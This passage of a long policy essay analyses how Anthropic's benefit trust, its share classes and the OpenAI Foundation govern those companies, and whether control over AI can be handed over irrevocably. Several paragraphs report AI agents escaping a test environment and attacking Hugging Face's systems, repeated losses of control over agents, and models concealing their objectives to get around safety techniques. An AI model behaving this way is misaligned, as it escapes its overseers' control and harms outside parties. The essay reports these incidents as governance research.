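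The trustees used these rights slowly. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. Directors elected by the trustees became a majority of the board in April 2026, about 17 months after the trustees gained the right to elect one. The board had grown to seven seats by then, and the trust's fourth director was Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other three were Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

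The trust-elected majority lasted about a month. Kreps stepped down in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops reports that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The charter gave the chief executive an extra vote to break ties, unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust kept all its legal rights, but its directors could no longer outvote the others on ordinary business.

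Earlier versions of the charter contained another clause that weakened the trust's majority. Decisions on matters listed in an unpublished agreement with investors could require the consent of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors. The trust's directors could not have settled those matters alone, because three directors out of five is 60% and four out of seven is 57%. Anthropic removed the clause from its charter in September 2026, though loops thinks the agreement itself probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

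The delays are hard to interpret. Suitable directors may be scarce, since many technology executives compete with Anthropic or do business with it. But the trust was created to act at critical moments, and it left a decisive seat empty for more than four months while the company prepared to go public.

### The company after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed that month, describes five classes of shares.

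| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
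| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The single Class F share has most of the votes for those seats, so the founders choose all three as long as they agree.

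A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. A founder loses his or her say by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days. Issuing new shares does not dilute it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they have more than 50.1% of the votes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Like Byrum, they can do this and keep voting control, in their case through the Class F share.

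Outside investors lost the most influence. In 2023, Anthropic created a board seat for its newer investors so that the board would hear their perspective. After the listing, the trust chooses four directors and the founders can choose the other three, so outside investors cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes. The trust's directors can outvote the founders' three only if all four agree, because a single one siding with the founders' directors would give them a majority.

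The trust's power also weakened a different check, the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from that requirement, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

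When the Class F share disappears, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic largely as they wish until then, and the trust to run it afterwards.

### Who can undo the trust

The founders could escape the trust's control by changing its terms, removing its share, influencing the choice of trustees, or suing them.

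#### Changing the trust's terms

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust with the shareholders' agreement or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors' agreement. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would rise over time.

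Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement, Anthropic's charter and the main contracts between Anthropic and the trust all use the same procedures for changes that would materially affect the trust. The trust agreement was unpublished, but the charter is a public record. AI Lab Watch found two ways for shareholders to approve a change.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
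| Three groups voting separately | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A investors' shares, and of the other investors' voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| Everyone voting together, without the trust | 75% of the votes | 85% of the votes |

Until late 2025, simple majorities of three groups were enough, though accounts of the trust often mention only the 85% threshold. This was a lower bar than the "sufficiently large supermajorities" in Anthropic's announcement suggests. AI Lab Watch called that description odd and misleading if it referred to this rule.

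The founders needed the support of both early and later investors to use the first method, and of nearly everyone with a vote to use the second. Investors could not use the first method without the founders, and could use the second only if the founders had too few votes to block it. Amazon and Google had invested heavily but held no voting shares, so they could not take part.

These thresholds applied to a company with no publicly traded shares. After the listing, Class A shareholders together have at most 49.9% of general votes, so outside investors cannot pass anything that needs a majority of those votes on their own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust, which fits other reports about the employees' shares. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders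 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes them as a vote on specified protections.

Morley and colleagues justified the failsafe in 2023 as a way to protect shareholders from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, outside shareholders can no longer use it without the founders, but the founders can use it with the support of people who work for them.

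The protection employees provide depends first on how many of them must agree. If a bare majority is enough, the founders need to persuade only people they already lead, which may be easier than winning over several groups of investors. A requirement close to the old 85% would be much harder to meet. Employees may also refuse, since they understand the technology better than most investors do and many presumably joined because of the company's mission.

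But Anthropic's employees own shares too, and they may be loyal to the founders in the kind of crisis the trust exists for. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's employees might well react the same way, and they would have a formal vote to use.

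#### Removing the share or changing the charter

The trust's rights over the board come from the Class T share, so the founders could also try to remove the share. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, shortly before the listing, let the company convert it into an ordinary share only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. A review by loops found no provision in that charter for shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch had read the 2024 charter in much the same way, but found two of its articles hard to reconcile and said it lacked the background to spot a hidden loophole. Delaware law also offers some protection, since it generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights.

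The 2024 charter also required at least 75% of the directors to approve a change to the trust's rights. On a board of five with three directors chosen by the trust, at least four had to agree, including at least two of the trust's three. On a full board of seven, the same rule would require at least six, including at least three of the trust's four. The trust can remove its own directors, so it was well protected against changes to the charter as long as it filled its seats.

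But the charter protects only the share. Anyone who can rewrite the trust agreement could presumably replace the trustees who vote the share, or change their duties, without amending the charter.

The Class T share has no expiry date. According to KSL, Anthropic's prospectus nevertheless includes plans for the share to cease to exist or pass to someone not bound by the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would then still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but these are a much weaker constraint than the trust because Delaware enforces them only lightly.

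#### Choosing the trustees

The founders cannot appoint or dismiss a trustee by themselves. They influence appointments through the company's right to be consulted, and they can make a trustee's job more or less pleasant, but the trustees are free to ignore them.

Unpublished documents may contain further rules. When loops wrote in October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and the trust did not have to file anything publicly. The charter implied that the trust had also signed an unpublished voting agreement with the company's shareholders. Such agreements sometimes commit the parties to vote for particular directors, but outsiders could not check whether this one did.

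#### Going to court

Under the trust agreement, the company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not give the required percentage or holding period.

AI Lab Watch first raised the concern that shareholders could use this right to subvert the trust. It later reported that an independent person had called the right a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the rules. That is largely correct, because Delaware judges rarely interfere with honest trustees. But the trust's purpose includes profit, so shareholders could at least argue that the trustees had sacrificed too much of it. Part-time trustees might worry about a threat to sue them personally, like the one the Ben & Jerry's directors alleged, even if they expected to win.

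A bigger problem is that nobody may be willing to sue when the trustees do too little. If they stopped paying attention to safety, only the company they had failed to supervise and shareholders who might be profiting from the neglect could take them to court. The attorney general has no role here. Most people would also find it hard to ask the court for a new enforcer, as Fenwater's towns might, because the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity and they have the same interest in that as everyone else.

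### Why the designers left a way out

Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but thought that people rarely get something like this right the first time. The trust's powers and the number of votes needed to override them would therefore both increase over time. This would make mistakes easier to correct early on, when the company had little experience of the trust, and make the trust stronger later, when the company knew more and its technology was more dangerous.

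This is a sensible way to introduce an untested institution. Anthropic kept to the timetable in its charter, and the trust became harder to override in November 2025. The failsafe may also have reassured investors, who were putting billions of dollars into a company whose board they would not control.

The arrangement after the listing is harder to justify on these grounds, because it changes who can override the trust and may make overriding it easier. A reasonable argument for it is that a failsafe held by public shareholders could endanger the mission, since anyone can buy listed shares, including a competitor, a hostile government or a fund that wants a quick profit. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If that is true, it makes sense to give them the failsafe, but the trust is most useful if that description turns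 out to be false.

### Whether the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, made the best-known criticism of the trust. It points out that shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not said how large a majority this required or who held the votes. The company had therefore not shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes.

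Later evidence answers part of this criticism. The charter revealed the thresholds, which the critic at AI Lab Watch tentatively came to think were reasonable. Amazon and Google have no votes. The trust eventually elected a majority of the board, which is normally enough to replace a chief executive. Since the listing, outside investors cannot override the trust without the founders' help, so the trust is now stronger against pressure from Wall Street than the essay suggested.

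The criticism is stronger if one considers the founders' position. Suppose they want to release a new model, but the trust's four directors outvote the founders' three and delay it because the safety tests are incomplete. The founders cannot dismiss the four directors or the trustees, and Anthropic is unlikely to sue because those four directors are a majority of its board.

The founders could try to reverse the decision by persuading just one of the four. They could brief the trustees on a competitor's progress and the harm a delay would do, and hope the trustees would choose more sympathetic directors. If they owned enough shares, they could threaten to sue as shareholders. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also ask the employees to help overrule the trust.

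Each of these takes time and needs someone else's consent, whereas Okell could replace her own trustees without anyone's consent. The founders would also have to explain to hundreds of people why the directors were wrong about the safety tests, and one of those people might tell the press. The trust can therefore make the founders argue their case, and it can stop them if its directors stay united and enough employees refuse to help. But the people the model might harm have no vote at any stage, and no right to see the agreement that governs the trustees who are supposed to act for them.

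## The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a public purpose, but it is a nonprofit corporation rather than a trust. It appoints all the directors of the company that develops and sells the AI. Two state attorneys general can go to court to enforce the Foundation's purpose, whereas the right to enforce Anthropic's trust belongs mainly to Anthropic and its shareholders.

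### How a nonprofit corporation commits its assets

Like a European foundation, a nonprofit corporation owns its property itself and usually has no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation states a purpose that its directors must pursue, and charity and tax law bar the corporation from distributing profits to insiders.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware corporation of this kind, with a board that chooses its own successors. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general also supervises nonprofits from other states that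 do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

A donor can also give money to a nonprofit corporation for a specific purpose, and a court may find that the corporation holds the gift in charitable trust. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, made this argument about his donations to OpenAI.

OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors were giving. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board.

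### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do this.

But OpenAI depended on its staff, and the board could not make them stay. Gioino reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Had they left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and all but one of the original directors eventually left.

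The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lost to an owner who controlled the money and the chief executive. OpenAI's directors lost even though they had nearly every formal power. Fenwater's trustees could face the same problem if the company's engineers threatened to follow Okell to a rival.

People still disagree about why the board removed Altman. Fried and Reiter think the directors were at least partly trying to protect the safety mission. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The two explanations overlap, because a board that doesn't trust its chief executive can't rely on what he tells it about safety. Former directors later testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them.

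The effect on safety is also contested. Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. This account of events is fair, but some of the researchers might have left anyway, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed under a different CEO.

The employees' motives are unclear too. Many had a financial interest in the company's success, which gave them a reason to oppose a decision that could have destroyed it. They may also have trusted Altman, or thought that the board had explained its decision badly.

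### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated.

In April 2025 more than fifty organisations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to halt OpenAI's conversion, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025). They said up to $300 billion in charitable assets was at stake. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". OpenAI had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control when it sent this letter in May.

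The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. They had reason to take credit, but the claim is plausible because either could have challenged the restructuring in court.

OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion.

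The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, the Foundation will receive about a quarter of the gains instead of everything above the cap. However, it can start spending much sooner. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan.

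### What the Foundation can do

The main terms are in agreements with the two attorneys general. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the Foundation's powers in detail.

| Subject | The Foundation's power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The company's directors | Appoint all of them and remove any of them | Lasts only while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares |
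| The company's mission, a sale of the company, or new shares that can elect directors | Veto, with some exceptions for new shares | Also depends on the Class N shares |
| Safety | A committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee's contract with the company is unpublished |
| Staff, technology and other support | Obtain what it reasonably needs from the company free of charge, with the Foundation's board settling disputes | This contract is unpublished too |

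The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could appoint the replacement.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty. But Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's charter does not define "safety and security". A narrow definition would leave most decisions under the weaker balancing duty.

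OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee can step in. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, gave some evidence in May 2026, when he testified that it had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. The public does not know which models were delayed or for how long.

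A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not released the models behind these agents, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack. But the committee also oversees how the company develops its models, so it could have demanded safer testing if it had known about the danger.

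Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public does not know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be deciding whether to remove themselves.

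The agreements required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter was the only one until September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. Christiano joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter can object to decisions, but the other nine Foundation directors can outvote them.

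Directors who sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's board know the business well, whereas Anthropic's trustees must ask Anthropic for information. But the same person can owe different duties on each board, and OpenAI must train its shared directors on these differences every year. OpenAI's own chief compliance officer helps provide the training.

Several directors have other ties to the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment from October 2026, cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, but this cannot be entirely true, because D'Angelo was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

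The Foundation itself has a similar conflict. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so delaying a profitable model could reduce the money it has for charity. Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits, so it does not face this problem. Bracy notes that OpenAI's Foundation could sell its 26% stake and keep control through its separate Class N shares. She presents this as a risk for investors, but a sale could make the Foundation a more independent supervisor.

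### How the terms could change

The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, which carry most of the Foundation's control. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to challenge the decision in court as a breach of the directors' duties to the mission, but not the power to veto it.

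The memorandum can end only if the Foundation and the attorney general both agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot leave it unilaterally. But a future attorney general could release the Foundation or accept weaker terms, and the public, whom the agreement exists to benefit, would have no vote.

OpenAI may soon have a reason to ask for changes to the agreement, since it filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure was putting off investors. Campaigners want changes in the other direction, and in the Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), they asked Bonta to reopen the agreement because of evidence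 from Musk's lawsuit. The terms were still in place when Not For Private Gain reviewed them in September, and the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring.

### Musk v OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He later left, founded a competing AI company, and sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by using a charity's resources to build a business for private profit, and had unjustly enriched themselves. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal.

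OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also argued his gifts were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. They pointed out that the nonprofit's stake had made it one of the best-funded charities in the world.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on any of this. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as too late. The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

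The verdict therefore does not settle whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether a donor like him can enforce one, but it shows how a time limit can defeat a donor's claim. Because a nonprofit can move away from its purpose gradually over many years, a donor who sues at the first sign may have little evidence, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more.

Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest, because his own company competes with OpenAI and would benefit if the court weakened it. If OpenAI's founders had used a Delaware purpose trust in 2015 and named Musk as its enforcer, he would have had a clear right to sue but the same conflict of interest.

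The lawsuit still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Kolter described the committee's delays in his testimony. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that can halt releases.

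### The state as enforcer

OpenAI cannot choose or dismiss an attorney general, whereas Okell chose Daniel Marsh as her enforcer and could replace him. The attorneys general probably won more than Marsh could have. They helped preserve the nonprofit's control and obtained regular meetings with its leaders. California can also hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense.

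But a state has interests of its own. The first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and several of the opening clauses are about jobs and economic growth. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions Bonta won. The promise may be good for Californians, but it does little for the rest of humanity. It also suggests that a company can gain leverage over a state by threatening to leave.

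Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements offer stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. She questions how independent directors can be when they serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also says outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, since it has to publish so little.

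Fried has almost the opposite worry. He thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the board was in 2023, and that a future board could again harm both investors and the mission. Investors cannot remove the directors, which Fried and Reiter attribute partly to supervision by the two states, which made it hard for OpenAI to reduce the nonprofit's power. Fried does not expect the current directors to do anything drastic.

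Aprill's concern seems more pressing while nine people sit on both boards, though Fried's would matter more if the Foundation became truly independent. An attorney general can act on either problem only if the directors break the law, and a board that never halts a release, or halts too many, may be acting legally.

In November 2026 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and any profits from the alleged violations. Any penalty the Foundation pays would presumably come from money meant for charity. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that a company spokesman said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI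 for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but no charity law. Bonta could bring such a case against an AI company with no charitable purpose. The state can therefore act against dangerous conduct without proving that the Foundation's directors betrayed their mission, but the court may never decide whether they did.

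Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 such incidents. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A private enforcer would have had less power to investigate, because an attorney general can issue subpoenas before suing, while a private person usually has to sue first.

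## Whether a trust can make a transfer of control over AI irrevocable

Anthropic's trust agreement includes a way to override the trustees, and OpenAI's Foundation can give up the shares that carry most of its power. Neither company has put control of itself beyond recall. A founder who wanted to go that far would be relying on four claims:

1. A lawyer can draft an instrument that neither the founder nor the founder's allies can undo.
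2. Whoever elects an AI company's directors commands its AI systems.
3. The company and its systems will stay as important as they were on the day of the transfer.
4. The people who receive control will not become masters in their turn.

If the first three are true, a founder can permanently give up control over AI. The founder also needs the fourth to show that doing so would make the people who depend on the AI freer.

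### An instrument that Okell cannot undo

The law treats an AI company's voting shares much as it treats Fenwater's, so we can use Okell's case to test the first claim. Suppose she asks her lawyer for a trust that would stay in force even if she came to hate it. The lawyer chooses a Delaware purpose trust, which can hold company shares for ever, and drafts eleven clauses.

| Clause | Terms | What it prevents |
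|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Okell transfers all 1,000 voting shares and gives up any right to revoke the trust or to consent to changes | Revocation, and changes that Delaware allows when a living settlor agrees |
| Excluded people | Okell, her relatives, her past and present employees, and any company they own can never hold an office in the trust or fill one | Control through a friend, or through ownership of the trustee |
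| Trustees | Five people serve single eight-year terms and elect their successors; only a court can remove them, for misconduct or incapacity | Dismissal, and pressure over reappointment |
| Purpose | Keep Fenwater independent and its software safe and affordable, with fees that rise no faster than its costs | An aim that almost nothing breaches |
| Sale | The trustees may not sell the shares or vote for a sale or merger of the company | A takeover, even at a high price |
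| Changes | Nobody may amend, merge or decant the trust, and every clause is a material purpose | Changes made without a court |
| Enforcement | Two outside enforcers owe fiduciary duties, and either can sue alone; any town can ask the court to replace them | A silent enforcer |
| Money | An endowment that Fenwater cannot touch pays the trustees and enforcers, subject to a yearly audit | Pressure through unpaid fees |
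| Company charter | Only the trustees can approve new voting shares or rules on who may be a director | Dilution, and rules that disqualify the trust's directors |
| Failure | If the trust ends, the shares go to a named charity with a similar aim, never to Okell or her heirs | Recovery by letting the trust fail |
| Publication | The instrument and every related agreement are public | Secret promises |

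Okell can no longer direct the votes by herself. She would have to persuade three of the five trustees. If they broke the trust's terms for her, she would also need both enforcers to raise no objection and all forty towns to do nothing.

However the trust is drafted, a court can still undo the original gift on some grounds. If Okell could not pay her debts when she made the gift, her creditors can usually challenge it for about four years. She or her heirs could also claim that someone deceived or pressured her into signing, or that she seriously misunderstood the document. Independent advice and an audit of her finances beforehand would make either kind of challenge hard to win.

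The Court of Chancery keeps its power to redirect the shares if the trust's purpose fails. Lenders are a more practical danger, because the ban on a sale binds the trustees but not Fenwater's creditors. If Fenwater goes bankrupt, a court can cancel the voting shares and approve a sale to a buyer the trustees would have refused. The court could even approve a sale to Okell after close scrutiny. The legislature can also change the law that every clause of the trust depends on.

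Okell can also still talk to the trustees. A ban on contact would be hard to enforce, and it would cut the trustees off from the person who knows the company best.

The first claim is mostly true. Okell would need a court, a legislature or willing trustees to get what she wants, and she controls none of them. The founder of an AI company could sign a similar document if investors would put billions of dollars into a company whose trustees they could never remove. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose such an arrangement.

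### From votes to AI systems

Trustees elect directors, and the directors appoint a chief executive. The chief executive instructs the staff who train and run the models. Company law secures only the election of the directors and the appointment of the chief executive. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it. Directors who want to stop a model must rely on engineers to switch it off, or to find every copy if the directors want it destroyed.

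The engineers may not cooperate with the trustees. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Fried and Reiter think the same fear may now deter OpenAI's directors from slowing a project, since the key engineers could take it to another company or start their own. They cite a *Harvard Law Review* note which argues that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about the mission. Employees who care more about the mission can resist too, so a few hundred people whom no trustee appointed have something close to a veto.

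Suppliers of computing power have another kind of leverage over Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing and has $131 billion in hand. If the trust's directors held back a major model for a year, Anthropic would lose the income it needs to meet those commitments, though how much it would still owe depends on the contracts. Some suppliers, such as Google, also build competing models, so they have their own interest in what Anthropic releases.

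Even a board with loyal staff and patient suppliers may not fully control the AI. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so the company could lose sight of parts of its own operations. The prospectus also warns that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. A director's power to dismiss a chief executive who hides things would not help against a model that does so undetected.

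It is unclear who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a university programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

### Pressure from the government

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars its products from defence work.

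Courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic could lawfully be labeled a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label that the Pentagon had imposed under a different rule. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

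*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court majority held the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work. A trust like Anthropic's is supposed to produce a board that can restrict the company's models for the sake of safety. The court accepted that ability as a reason for the government to shut the company out, so its reasoning matters for any trust over an AI company.

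In June the government had intervened more directly, ordering Anthropic through an export control directive to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June the company announced that it had disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not tell quickly enough who was foreign. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The trustees could not have changed the order, even by replacing every director they had elected.

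Governments can also influence trustees without ordering anything. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on safety may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon may put off customers. Trustees who worry about these risks may start to prefer directors whom the government likes.

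Anthropic, however, kept to its refusal for months and completed a record stock market listing while the case was running, so a company can evidently refuse a government and survive. But the reports attribute the refusal to chief executive Dario Amodei, not to the trust.

A government could go further and seize the voting shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or control the company by seizing 51% for $102 million. Control of Anthropic would cost even less relative to the company's size, because the trust's share and the founders' special share together elect the whole board and neither has any claim on profits. By seizing those two shares, the government could control a company that hoped to list at $1.4 trillion.

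The government would have to pay compensation, which courts generally measure by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. A trust that draws no income from its share and cannot sell it would lose little money. Porcaro doubts that the compensation would be zero, since control is worth something, but thinks it could be far below the company's value. He also expects lawsuits and departing engineers, and says a court might be sceptical of such a novel move. A president acting without Congress would face a further challenge.

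Seizure is unlikely for now, but no clause in a trust instrument can rule it out. Separating the votes from the money lets a founder protect the mission without taking anything from investors, but it also makes the votes cheap to seize. Okell's 1,000 voting shares pay no dividends, so her trust has the same weakness.

The second claim is therefore usually true. Trustees who elect the directors can change an AI company's leaders and, through them, its policies. But they are least likely to be in command in the situations a trust like Anthropic's is meant for, when the staff revolt, money runs short or the government intervenes.

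### Whether the company stays important

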